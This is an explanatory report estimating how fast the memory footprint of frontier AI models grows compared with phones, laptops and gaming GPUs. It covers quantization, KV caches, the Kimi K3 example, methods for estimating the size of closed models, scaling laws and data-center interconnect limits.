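# Growth in the memory needs of frontier AI models compared with the memory of phones, laptops and gaming GPUs

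## What a model must hold in memory, and what devices offer

Frontier models, the most capable AI models at any given time, run in data centers on groups of linked chips. Phones, laptops and gaming PCs run much smaller models, mainly because they have less memory. One of the largest models that anyone can download takes up about 1,560 gigabytes, while the average new phone has 8.5 gigabytes of working memory. Small models keep improving, though, and some now do work that required a data center a few years ago.

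Both trends matter for AI safety. As long as a dangerous ability needs data-center hardware, the companies and governments that control that hardware have some influence over who uses it. They lose most of that influence once the ability runs on consumer devices. How soon this happens depends partly on how fast frontier models grow and how fast small ones improve.

### Why the weights must be close to the processor

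A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training sets the parameters, which most people in the field call weights. The two words are interchangeable when counting memory. The model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a short word or part of a longer one. To write an answer, it computes one token, adds it to the text, and computes the next from the longer text.

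Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, divide a model's work into two phases. First the model processes the whole prompt in parallel, which keeps the chip's arithmetic units busy. Then it generates tokens one at a time. For each token, the processor has to fetch the weights from memory again and uses each one only once, so the arithmetic units spend most of this phase waiting.

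According to *Pipeline-Native Transformers* (2026), an ordinary computer processor does about a trillion operations per second but receives only about 50 gigabytes per second from main memory, so it must do about 20 operations per byte to stay busy. Generating one token at a time requires only about a fifth of that, so the processor mostly waits for data. A model with 16 GB of weights, read at 50 GB per second, therefore cannot produce more than about three tokens per second, however fast the processor is. Memory has also been falling behind processors. Ma and Patterson (2026) report in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* that the arithmetic speed of NVIDIA's GPUs (graphics processors, which also do most AI work) rose 80-fold from 2012 to 2022 by one standard measure, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold.

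### The footprint formula

The memory footprint of a model is the number of bytes it occupies while running:

$$\text{footprint} = \frac{\text{total parameters} \times \text{bits per weight}}{8} + \text{KV cache} + \text{working space}$$

The division by 8 turns bits into bytes.

A model's total parameters are all its weights. Many large models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. The weights used for a given token are the active parameters, and they largely determine the computation and memory traffic per token. The memory footprint depends on the total, because the next token may go to different experts and so, as Patel and Singh point out, all the experts have to stay in memory. Mixtral 8×7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, has 46.7 billion parameters and activates 12.9 billion per token. At 16 bits per weight, it takes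 93.4 GB, while the active parameters alone would take about 26 GB.

A model's weights usually start at 16 bits, or two bytes, each, so Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion weights, takes 16 GB. Quantization means storing each weight in fewer bits. At 4 bits the same model takes 4 GB, with some loss of accuracy that depends on the method.

The KV cache (for "keys" and "values") holds what the model has computed about the text so far, so that it need not compute it again for every new token. In ordinary attention, the mechanism that relates each token to the earlier ones, the cache grows in proportion to the text. For one user, at 16 bits per number, its size in bytes is

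$$2 \times \text{layers} \times \text{key-value heads} \times \text{head dimension} \times \text{tokens} \times 2$$

where the first 2 counts keys and values and the last 2 is bytes per number. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, which gives about 131 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 4,096 tokens then costs 537 MB. At 131,072 tokens, a length usually written as 128K (more than the original model accepts, but it shows the growth), the cache reaches 17.2 GB and exceeds the weights. The older Llama 2 7B has a less economical design and would need 68.7 GB for a text of that length, five times its own weights.

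Working space holds the temporary results of the arithmetic. For a single user it is usually the smallest of the three terms.

Distillation produces a separate, smaller model and leaves the large one the same size, so the formula has no term for it. A developer trains the smaller model on the outputs or internal signals of the larger, stronger model, and the smaller model picks up part of its ability.

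An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run. It is not necessarily open source, since its license may restrict what people do with the weights. Outsiders can use the model's files to calculate how much memory it needs, while for most closed models they have to estimate.

### Where the weights can sit

Devices have several kinds of memory, and the larger kinds tend to be slower. The table gives one example of each. The figures for HBM, system RAM, phone memory and flash are ballpark values from Ma and Patterson. The graphics card's capacity comes from NVIDIA's *GeForce RTX 5090* and its bandwidth from HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090 Founders Edition Review*. The last column gives an upper limit on speed, calculated by dividing the bandwidth by 4.25 GB, the size of an 8-billion-parameter model's weights at 4.25 bits each.

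| Where the weights sit | Example | Capacity | Bandwidth | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM, in data centers | one HBM4 stack | 48 GB | 1,638 GB/s | about 385 |
| VRAM | RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | about 1,800 GB/s | about 420 |
| Unified memory | 128 GB desktop | 128 GB | a few hundred GB/s | 50 to 100 |
| System RAM | one DDR5 module | 64 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 |
| Phone memory | one LPDDR5 module | 16 GB | 51 GB/s | 12 |
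| Flash storage | one flash card | 4,096 GB | 4 GB/s | about 1 |

VRAM is the memory on a graphics card. It is fast, but the manufacturer fixes the amount and the owner can't add more. System RAM is the ordinary working memory of a PC, and owners can often extend it, but it feeds the processor at a small fraction of VRAM's speed. (HBM looks no better than the gaming card in the table only because the row shows a single stack. A data-center GPU carries eight.)

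Unified memory is one pool that the processor and the graphics unit share. Its chips are often the type used in phones, and makers connect many of them side by side to get more bandwidth. This makes it faster than system RAM but slower than VRAM. It also has more capacity than a gaming card. For example, Microsoft's Surface RTX Spark Dev Box, a developer machine, has 128 GB, according to Wccftech. Flash storage, which keeps a device's files when the power is off, has by far the most capacity and the lowest speed of these kinds of memory.

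A model never gets all of a device's memory. A phone's memory also holds the operating system, the camera and radio software and any open apps, and the system shuts down programs that try to use too much. On a laptop, the browser takes up memory too. A graphics card uses part of its VRAM for the screen image, and a game can fill most of the rest. The share left for a model varies too much to give one figure, but phones have little memory to spare. *Mobile DRAM Contract Prices Continue Rising in 2Q26, Pressuring Smartphone Production* (TrendForce, 2026) reports that phone brands are working with app developers to make apps use less memory. If an average phone could spare half of its 8.5 GB, the 8-billion-parameter model in the table would fill that half exactly, leaving no room for a KV cache.

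### A worked example: Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. The model card, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion total parameters and 104 billion active ones, with each token passing through 16 of 896 experts. K3 is close to the frontier, though Moonshot AI acknowledges in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that it trails the strongest closed models of that summer, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

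K3's developers trained it to work with a 4-bit format called MXFP4. Four bits can distinguish only 16 values, which is too coarse for weights that differ widely in size. The format therefore puts weights in groups of 32 and gives each group a shared 8-bit scaling factor. That adds 8/32 of a bit to each weight, so the real cost is 4.25 bits, as *Cruella* (2026), a paper on chip designs for such formats, works out. For K3 this gives

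$$\frac{2.8 \times 10^{12} \times 4.25}{8} \approx 1.49 \times 10^{12}\ \text{bytes} = 1.49\ \text{TB}$$

The actual download is somewhat larger, at 1.56 TB on the day of release (Willison, 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The difference comes from parts that the developers left at higher precision. According to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*, these include the attention layers, the output layer, the image-processing part and two "shared" experts that every token uses. By the count in GrEarl's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, a volunteer's conversion of the model, the 4-bit experts hold 2.72 trillion of the 2.78 trillion parameters and so take about 1.445 TB. The remaining 60 billion or so, at 16 bits, take another 0.12 TB, which brings the total to within half a percent of the download size.

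The size gap is the frontier model's footprint divided by the memory of a given device. For K3's weights on the RTX 5090, with 32 GB:

$$\frac{1{,}560}{32} \approx 49$$

For the average phone of 2026, which TrendForce expects to have 8.5 GB:

$$\frac{1{,}560}{8.5} \approx 184$$

Manufacturers count memory in binary gigabytes, which are 7 percent larger than the decimal gigabytes used for file sizes. Correcting for this makes the gaps about 45 and 171. The memory that other programs use has a much larger effect. On a phone that can spare half of its memory, the gap of 184 becomes 367.

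These figures cover only the weights, but for K3 the other two terms add little. Most of its layers use a form of attention that keeps a fixed amount of state however long the text gets. The rest add about 27 kilobytes per token, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026), written by the developers of a program for serving models. At K3's maximum of about a million tokens, that comes to 28 GB, which is less than 2 percent of the weights but would nearly fill an RTX 5090. Working space is also small. GrEarl, whose conversion cuts K3 to about 2.7 bits per weight, lacks the hardware to run it but passes on a report from a user who ran it on an Amazon cloud server with eight data-center GPUs. The user reported that 865 binary gigabytes of files occupied 869 once loaded.

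A 2 TB flash drive could store K3 and costs far less than 1.56 TB of VRAM, but a PC would take too long to read the weights from it. For each token, K3 needs about 49 billion expert weights at 4.25 bits and some 55 billion others at 16 bits, or roughly 136 GB. Reading that much at 4 GB per second takes about 34 seconds, so an answer of 300 tokens would take nearly three hours. Even a data-center server can be too small for K3. Vessl's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, another 4-bit version, did not fit on a server with eight of NVIDIA's H200 chips, so vessl used two such servers.

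### Size gap and capability lag

The size gap shows whether a frontier model itself will fit on a device. K3, for example, is 49 times too large for a gaming card. Capability lag is the time between a frontier model reaching some level of ability and a model that fits on the device matching it. The smaller model may have a different design and a different developer.

A third quantity, the lag of open-weight models behind the leading closed ones, is easy to confuse with the capability lag of devices but is normally shorter. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that it was less than a year. That comparison covers open models of any size, including ones like K3 that no phone can run. Only some open models fit on a phone or a gaming card, and these are rarely the strongest.

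The size gap can widen while the lag stays constant. Suppose a device always has 32 GB of memory, while frontier models need 1,500 GB this year, 3,000 GB next year and 6,000 GB the year after. The models' needs go from about 47 to 94 to 188 times the device's memory. If a model that needs only 32 GB and does the same work comes out two years after each frontier model, the lag stays at two years even though the size gap has quadrupled.

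There is a catch, though. In this example developers had to fit the first model's ability into a 47th of the space, and the third model's into a 188th, in the same two years. A simple model makes the relation clearer. Let $G$ be the size gap when the frontier model comes out, and let $S$ be the factor by which the memory needed for a fixed level of ability shrinks each year, relative to what the device has. If the shrinking goes on steadily and hits no floor, then

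$$\text{lag in years} = \frac{\log G}{\log S}$$

With $S = 10$, a number chosen only for easy arithmetic, a gap of 49 means a lag of 1.7 years. Doubling the gap to 98 raises the lag to 2.0 years, an increase of less than four months. $S$ would have to be about 15 instead of 10 to keep the lag at 1.7 years with the doubled gap.

The lag can also hold steady if the extra parameters add little ability. If a developer adds experts mainly to save computation, the bigger model may be no harder for a small one to match, and the formula then overstates the lag. The lag can also lengthen while the gap stays the same. With a gap of 49, it would grow from 1.7 years to 2.4 if $S$ fell from 10 to 5.

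## How large the most capable models are, and how outsiders estimate it

The developers of the strongest closed models mostly do not disclose parameter counts. Outsiders estimate them mainly from the price and speed of the service or from how many obscure facts a model can recall. Open-weight models provide a more reliable series of parameter counts.

### From GPT-1 to the low point of 2024

OpenAI's GPT-1, released in 2018, had 117 million parameters. GPT-3, released two years later, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. GPT-4 followed two years and nine months after that, in March 2023, with about 1.8 trillion, roughly ten times as many as GPT-3. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), a newsletter article for the research group Epoch AI, uses these figures. OpenAI published the sizes of GPT-1 and GPT-3 but withheld GPT-4's, so the 1.8 trillion figure comes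 from leaks.

Model sizes then fell. Erdil noted that if the trend from GPT-3 to GPT-4 had continued, the largest models at the end of 2024 would have had close to 10 trillion parameters. Instead, Erdil estimated around 200 billion for GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, and around 400 billion for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best. The two best open-weight models in December 2024, by one widely used index, were also relatively small. Mistral Large 2 had 123 billion parameters and Llama 3.3 had 70 billion, and both did better than the original GPT-4 on benchmarks overall. Developers had several reasons to build smaller models, including the cost of serving a sudden surge of users.

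For a while, this brought frontier models much closer to fitting on consumer hardware. At 8 bits per weight, the original GPT-4 would take 1,800 GB, or 56 times the memory of an RTX 5090, while a GPT-4o with 200 billion parameters would take 200 GB, about six times the card's memory. Erdil did not expect the shrinkage to last and gave an 80 percent chance that most models of the next generation would have more parameters than GPT-4.

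### The open-weight series

Among open-weight models the return to growth is easy to follow. The table lists the models that mark it.

| Model | Developer | Release | Total parameters | Compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 405 billion | |
| DeepSeek V3 | DeepSeek | December 2024 | 671 billion | × 1.66 |
| Kimi K2 | Moonshot AI | July 2025 | 1.04 trillion | × 1.55 |
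| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | × 1.54 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | July 2026 | 2.8 trillion | × 1.75 |

The technical report *Kimi K2* (2025) rounds the model's size to 1 trillion parameters. A survey, *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026), gives a more exact figure of 1.04 trillion. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the largest open-weight model when it came out, according to Willison in *DeepSeek releases V4 preview models*. It remained the largest for only three months.

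From Llama 3.1 405B to Kimi K3 took two years, so the growth per year is

$$\left(\frac{2{,}800}{405}\right)^{1/2} \approx 2.6$$

which means a doubling about every eight and a half months. The result does not depend much on starting with Llama. Grok-1, which xAI released in March 2024, had 314 billion parameters by the list in Tramel (2026), in *synthetic pretraining tracker*, and starting there also gives about 2.6.

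Memory needs grew more slowly than this because newer models store each weight in fewer bits. Llama 3.1 405B takes 810 GB at its original 16 bits per weight, and K3 takes 1,560 GB at roughly 4 bits. Memory needs therefore less than doubled in two years, growing about 39 percent a year.

Later releases in 2026 have not been larger than K3. Alibaba released the weights of Qwen3.8-Max in August, a few weeks after K3 (*Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*). It has 2.4 trillion parameters, of which 95 billion are active per token, according to NVIDIA's guide to running it. In late October Mistral released Large 4, which has 1 trillion parameters (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). Moonshot AI released K3's successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in early November. It has the same total and active parameter counts as K3, according to Hermes (2026) in *2.8 Trillion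 Parameters And No Partnership Label*.

### Estimating size from price and speed

The price and speed of a closed model give clues to its size, because a larger model takes longer to read from memory and occupies more chips. People in the field call this reasoning inference economics, where "inference" means running a trained model.

A data center serves many users at once. At each step, the chips read the weights once and compute the next token for every user in the batch. With a few dozen users, the batch's tokens together use nearly all of an MoE model's experts, so the chips have to read almost all of the weights.

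A simplified example with GPT-4 gives an idea of the numbers. Suppose its 1.8 trillion weights take 8 bits each and sit on 16 of NVIDIA's H200 chips, each of which can read 4.8 TB per second. One pass over the weights then takes

$$\frac{1.8\ \text{TB}}{16 \times 4.8\ \text{TB/s}} \approx 0.023\ \text{seconds}$$

and no user can get more than about 43 tokens per second. If each chip costs $3 an hour and 32 users share every pass, a million tokens cost about $10 to produce. A model an eighth of the size, on the same chips and with the same number of users, could be up to eight times as fast at an eighth of the cost. Real systems fall short of these limits, partly because the chips have to exchange data with one another.

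Erdil used a more detailed model of the same kind, also with H200s at $3 an hour, and compared it with OpenAI's speeds and prices in late 2024. GPT-4o ran at 100 to 150 tokens per second per user and cost $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo reached at most about 55 tokens per second and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. OpenAI would need a model around an eighth the size of GPT-4 to comfortably exceed 100 tokens per second and make some profit at $10. An eighth of 1.8 trillion parameters is 225 billion, which Erdil rounded to 200 billion, warning that the estimate could easily be off by a factor of two.

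The argument about Claude 3.5 Sonnet's size was looser. Anthropic served it at about 60 tokens per second for $15 per million output tokens. A very well optimized setup might have served even the original GPT-4 at that speed and price without losing money. But Anthropic presumably charged well above its costs, so Sonnet had to be significantly smaller than GPT-4. Sonnet also stayed fast on texts of 100,000 tokens. Erdil called 400 billion parameters a reasonable guess.

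The method has obvious weak points. It takes the leaked size of GPT-4 as its yardstick, and outsiders know neither a company's profit margin nor how many users share a pass. Nor can it tell a model with 400 billion weights at 4 bits from one with 200 billion at 8 bits, since the chips read the same number of bytes for both. (That ambiguity does little harm here, because bytes are also what has to fit into a device's memory.)

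The relationship between price and model size also changes over time. Moonshot AI charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, the same as Anthropic charged for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but K3 has seven times as many parameters as Erdil guessed for Sonnet. Comparing prices only helps in estimating size when the models have similar designs and run on similar chips at about the same time.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

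Another way to estimate a model's size is to test how many obscure facts it can recall, as Bojie Li of Pine AI did in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (April 2026). To recall the year a small town was founded, a model must have stored it in its weights, because it cannot work the year out as it would a sum. Storing the year takes about 9 bits, since some 500 years are plausible. Earlier experiments found that models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so Li argues that the more such facts a model can recall, the more parameters it must have.

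The test has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. Li sorted them by giving them to six "landmark" models of increasing size, from one with half a billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each question belongs to the tier of the smallest landmark that answers it correctly, and the seventh tier contains the questions that none of the six answers correctly. Examples include the capital of Norway in the easiest tier, the founding year of Eliot, Maine, in the fifth, and the country where a mountain called Tadekho Hill is located (Canada) in the seventh. Another 345 questions name a computer scientist and ask for that person's field and one piece of supporting evidence, such as a paper or a co-author.

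A model's overall score $A$ is the average of its seven tier scores. Li plotted this score for open-weight models against their total parameters $N$, in billions, and fitted a straight line on a logarithmic scale:

$$A = \alpha \log_{10} N + \beta$$

In the current version of the paper, which uses 93 open models, $\alpha$ is 0.159 and $\beta$ is 0.242. Every tenfold increase in parameters therefore adds about 16 percentage points. To estimate the size of a closed model, one reads the line in the other direction. GPT-5.5 scores 82.6 percent, so

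$$\log_{10} N = \frac{0.826 - 0.242}{0.159} \approx 3.67$$

and $N$ is about 4,700 billion, or 4.7 trillion. Small differences in the score matter a lot here. One percentage point changes the estimate by 16 percent, and five points double it.

The method is useful for estimating memory needs because scores track total parameters more closely than active ones. Among the 41 MoE models in Li's sample, total parameters account for 67 percent of the variation in scores and active parameters for 41 percent. Recall at a given size has also barely changed between older and newer models, so a single line relating scores to size can be used for all of them.

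### The correction and the revised paper

The first version of the paper estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval from 3.2 to 29 trillion. The estimate spread widely online. Two outside researchers, whom Li thanks in the revised paper, then reran the released code and found two serious problems.

One problem was in the scoring. The first version deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed badly could end up with a negative score in the hard tiers. According to the paper, those negative scores counted in full, but the code replaced them with zero. This helped small models most, because they guess more often where a larger model would answer correctly or decline. Raising the small models' scores flattened the fitted line, so the same lead in score translated into a much larger lead in estimated size.

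The two researchers also flagged 131 of the 1,400 questions as ambiguous or wrong, mostly in the harder tiers. In 86 cases, the computer scientist in the question shared a name with at least one other researcher.

With both problems corrected, a tenfold increase in parameters was worth about 28 points instead of 15, and the estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion. The 90 percent interval ran from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion, a factor of more than 30 from end to end. One can object that the correction also made the line fit the open models less well, with the explained variation falling from 92 to 82 percent. At the upper end, though, the first version was clearly too high. It put Kimi K2.5, which has about 1 trillion parameters, at 3.1 trillion. The corrected line gave 0.68 trillion, which is too low but much closer. (K2.5 is one of the landmarks, and that inflates its score.)

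The two researchers concluded that a method whose answer depends this much on a scoring rule cannot support a specific number for the largest closed models. They did not present 1.5 trillion parameters as a good estimate of GPT-5.5's size. They still considered the core idea sound and hoped someone would carry it out more rigorously. Li agreed that the method could not yet reliably estimate the size of closed models.

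Unlike the version they tested, Li's revised paper has no penalty for wrong answers, so a wrong answer counts the same as a refusal and there are no negative scores to replace. An automated check also removed 89 questions, leaving 1,311. The revised paper adds ranges to its results and estimates GPT-5.5 at 4.7 trillion parameters, with a 90 percent interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. The 4.7 trillion estimate is half the original figure and three times the corrected one.

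Li defends the new rule by saying that it leaves nothing to adjust, and also reports the results under other rules. With the old penalty, the same GPT-5.5 answers give an estimate of 4.9 trillion parameters if negative scores are set to zero and 1.5 trillion if they are kept.

Without the penalty, a cautious model that declines to answer looks like a small one. On the new scale, with thinking mode off, the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus falls from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 538 billion in 4.7 and 236 billion in 4.8. Li attributes this to more frequent refusals and treats such estimates as lower bounds. With a penalty twice as heavy as the original, the estimate for Opus 4.7 rises to 1.5 trillion.

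Outside figures for GPT-4 and GPT-4o allow a rough check of the method. GPT-4 scored 68.6 percent, which corresponds to about 620 billion parameters on the revised line, about a third of the leaked 1.8 trillion. GPT-4o scored 65.4 percent, which corresponds to about 390 billion, roughly twice Erdil's estimate. Both outside figures fall within the method's 90 percent range, which spans a factor of 3.2 in each direction, but the GPT-4 figure is near the upper limit.

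The estimates are least reliable for the largest models. From about 1 trillion parameters up, the line is based on only three models: DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion, and Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 at about 1 trillion. Even V4 Pro is estimated at about a tenth of its actual size when its thinking mode is off. Adding Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, both released since, could extend the known part of the line to 2.8 trillion, so that some sizes could be interpolated rather than extrapolated.

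### The leading closed models of 2026

People in the industry have given a few hints. Michael Truell, chief executive of the coding company Cursor, said that Opus and GPT models were similar in size to Cursor's new model, which has 1.5 trillion parameters. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) thinks he meant Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, and estimates that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 are closer to 3 trillion. Gentic.news repeats a figure of 0.5 trillion for Grok 4.2 from a tweet. The table lists these figures alongside the fact-recall estimates.

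| Model | Li's revised estimate | 90 percent range | Other figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.1 trillion | 0.33 to 3.4 trillion | about 1.5 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion | about 3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion | about 1.5 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion | |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.69 trillion | 0.22 to 2.2 trillion | 0.5 trillion |

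The figures are compatible for every model except Opus 4.8, though ranges this wide make compatibility almost inevitable. For Opus 4.8, where the figures clearly conflict, Truell's remark is more believable because the model so often refuses to answer.

Some models are rumored to be much larger. Mythos, the Anthropic model from which Claude Fable 5 may be distilled, supposedly has 10 trillion parameters, and scaling01 writes that OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division are working on models of that size. No developer has confirmed a number.

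Outsiders have even less evidence about the models that came out later in the year. APXML's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model's parameters as undisclosed and gives a price of $50 per million output tokens, more than three times what Moonshot AI charges for K3. OpenAI may be charging more for a better model, so the price is weak evidence that Astra is also three times the size.

Databases of AI models contain many guesses about model size, and chart readers can easily miss how rough they are. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* draws on Epoch AI's records, which grade each entry by confidence. A "confident" entry can be off by a factor of 3 in either direction, a "likely" one by a factor of 10 and a "speculative" one by a factor of 31.

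On this evidence, the leading closed models of mid-2026 probably had between 1 and 5 trillion parameters, so K3 is a fair stand-in for them. A 10-trillion-parameter model, if one exists, would need about 5.3 TB to store all its weights at K3's 4.25 bits each. That is 166 times the memory of an RTX 5090, compared with 49 times for K3.

### Why growth rates disagree

In the spring of 2026, the market research firm Omdia found that frontier models had grown by only about 5 percent a year since 2021, after growing more than a hundredfold between 2019 and 2021, according to Electronic Specifier's *Frontier AI model growth slows as “small” models scale up*. By contrast, the open-weight series has grown by about 160 percent a year since 2024.

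Both can be right, because they start from different models. Very large MoE models already existed in 2021. Google's translation model GShard had passed 600 billion parameters in 2020, and Google's Switch Transformer, described in January 2021, had 1.6 trillion. Growth of 5 percent a year from that size gives about 2 trillion in spring 2026, a plausible size for a frontier model at that time. The figure that starts in 2019 can also be right, because the largest language model of that year, Google's T5, had 11 billion parameters, and the Switch Transformer had about 145 times as many.

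The same calculation with other starting and end points gives almost any answer one likes:

| From | To | Total growth | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 (2018) | GPT-3 (2020) | × 1,500 | × 39 |
| GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (March 2023) | × 10 | × 2.3 |
| Switch Transformer (January 2021) | DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | × 1.0 | × 1.0 |
| Switch Transformer (January 2021) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | × 1.75 | × 1.11 |
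| GPT-4 (March 2023) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | × 1.6 | × 1.14 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | × 6.9 | × 2.6 |
| Mistral Large 2, among the best open models in December 2024 | Kimi K3 (July 2026) | × 23 | × 7.2 |

Some of these rows compare different kinds of models. The Switch Transformer was a very large research model but far less capable than GPT-4, so a series that begins with it tracks the largest models rather than the most capable ones. Another row starts from Mistral Large 2, which was among the best open models in December 2024 but not the largest. DeepSeek V3, which has more than five times as many parameters, came out two weeks after Erdil's article.

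The rows from GPT-4 to K3 and from Llama to K3 are the most useful for projecting memory needs, but their growth rates differ widely. As scaling01 points out, K3 was the first open-weight model larger than the original GPT-4. Much of the rapid growth in open-weight models since 2024 therefore only brought them up to the size OpenAI had reached in 2023, and only the step from 1.8 to 2.8 trillion parameters went beyond it. If the largest closed models have about 3 trillion parameters, they too have less than doubled in size since GPT-4. If the rumors of 10 trillion are true, they have grown more than fivefold, mostly in the past year.

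The open-weight series has not grown since July. At a growth rate of 2.6 times a year, it would have reached about 3.9 trillion parameters by November, but the K3.1 Pro model that Moonshot AI released that month still had 2.8 trillion. This is still a short pause for a series that grows in jumps. By Moonshot AI's count, its Kimi models were the largest open models for nine of the twelve months before K3.

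## What will decide the size of the next frontier models

Past growth rates differ too widely to extrapolate, so a projection must be based on why developers choose a given model size. More training compute pushes sizes up, and the cost of serving many users pushes them down. The memory of linked data-center chips sets a soft limit on size.

### Why more training compute favors larger models

A developer with a fixed amount of computing power can spend it on a larger model or on more training text. Training takes roughly

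$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

arithmetic operations, where $N$ is the number of active parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Scaling laws are formulas that researchers fit to many smaller training runs. They predict how good a model will be for a given $N$ and $D$, and so which split of the budget is best.

In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws implying that developers should use most of any extra compute to train larger models. Under these laws, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model about 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. GPT-3 fits this pattern, since it has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or fewer than two tokens per parameter.

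Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind revised the advice in 2022. Their law, usually called Chinchilla after the model they trained to test it, has parameters and tokens growing in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. GPT-3 took about $3.15 \times 10^{23}$ operations. With $D = 20N$, the best model for that budget has

$$N = \sqrt{\frac{3.15 \times 10^{23}}{6 \times 20}} \approx 51\ \text{billion}$$

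parameters, less than a third of GPT-3's size, and reads about a trillion tokens. More compute still calls for a larger model under Chinchilla, but size grows only with the square root of compute. Ten times the compute means 3.2 times the parameters.

### Why models shrank after GPT-4

Erdil gives four reasons why frontier models shrank in 2023 and 2024, one of which is the change from the Kaplan to the Chinchilla scaling laws. That change could happen only once, so it cannot keep making models smaller.

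The other three have to do with what happens after training or around it. Demand for AI products grew rapidly after ChatGPT and GPT-4, probably far beyond what the companies had planned for. Both scaling laws minimize training compute and leave out the compute needed to serve the model, which is about $2N$ operations per token. A model with 100 billion active parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the Chinchilla ratio, takes $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train. Serving it has taken as many operations once it has processed 6 trillion tokens for customers, which happens quickly in a busy service. With that much use, training a smaller model on far more text than Chinchilla recommends takes less compute overall. Meta did this with Llama, keeping its 70-billion-parameter model the same size from Llama 2 to Llama 3 while increasing the training text from 2 trillion to 15 trillion tokens.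 Erdil thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic also distilled GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from larger models, in which case these companies had bigger models than the ones they sold.

Reasoning models gave developers another reason to keep models small. A chatbot used to be fast enough if it kept up with a human reader. A model that writes ten tokens of hidden reasoning for every token the user sees has to run much faster, and a smaller model does that more cheaply.

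Synthetic data, which is training text generated by other models, lets a developer increase the total compute used for training without needing a larger model. The developer can use a lot of compute to produce each token, for instance by generating many solutions to a problem and keeping the correct ones.

These last pressures still exist, but Erdil expected them to weaken. Demand would probably not jump so suddenly again, and there are likely limits to what very small models can do even with excellent data. Better hardware also favors larger models. With the same budget for answering a question, a small model can write more than a large one, but it may lose track of a long text or miss a complicated pattern. Those weaknesses matter more as the budget grows.

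### How large a model the hardware can serve quickly

Another reason 2024 was a low point is the way data-center chips are linked. A scale-up domain is a group of chips with connections fast enough to work on one model together. In NVIDIA's current 72-GPU rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, each GPU can exchange 3 TB per second with the others in the rack but only 0.45 TB per second with anything outside it. In an MoE model, every layer may send a token to experts on other chips, so developers prefer to keep all of a layer's experts inside one domain.

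A model that is too big for one domain can run on a chain of them, with the first layers in one rack and the next layers in another. Data then crosses the slow connection only once per rack. This makes the model slower, because each token has to pass through every rack in turn.

How long can the chain be? Suppose that weights fill half of each domain's memory and the users' KV caches fill the other half. Let $t$ be the time the chips need to read all of their memory once. With $k$ domains in the chain, a token waits for all the weights, which takes $k \times t/2$. It also waits for its own group of users' caches. Each domain works on only one group at a time, so this takes $t/2$ for the whole chain. One pass therefore takes

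$$\frac{(k+1)\,t}{2}$$

Suppose also that each user should get 80 tokens per second, and that the model produces three tokens per pass by guessing a few tokens ahead and checking them together. A pass can then take at most 37.5 milliseconds, so $k$ can be at most $75/t - 1$, with $t$ in milliseconds. A Rubin GPU has 288 GB of HBM and reads 19.2 TB per second, so $t$ is 15 milliseconds and the chain can have at most four racks. At 4 bits per weight, a terabyte of HBM holds a trillion parameters if weights fill half of it. Four racks with 20.7 TB each can therefore hold a model of about 83 trillion parameters.

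| Scale-up domain | HBM | Time to read it all | Longest chain | Largest 4-bit model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server with 8 H100s | 0.64 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 1.3 trillion |
| Server with 8 H200s | 1.1 TB | 29 ms | 1 | 1.1 trillion |
| Server with 8 B200s | 1.5 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 3.1 trillion |
| GB200 rack, 72 GPUs | 14 TB | 24 ms | 2 | 28 trillion |
| GB300 rack, 72 GPUs | 20.7 TB | 36 ms | 1 | 21 trillion |
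| Rubin rack, 72 GPUs | 20.7 TB | 15 ms | 4 | 83 trillion |
| Rubin Ultra "Kyber" rack, 144 GPUs, as announced | 147 TB | about 16 ms | 3 | about 440 trillion |
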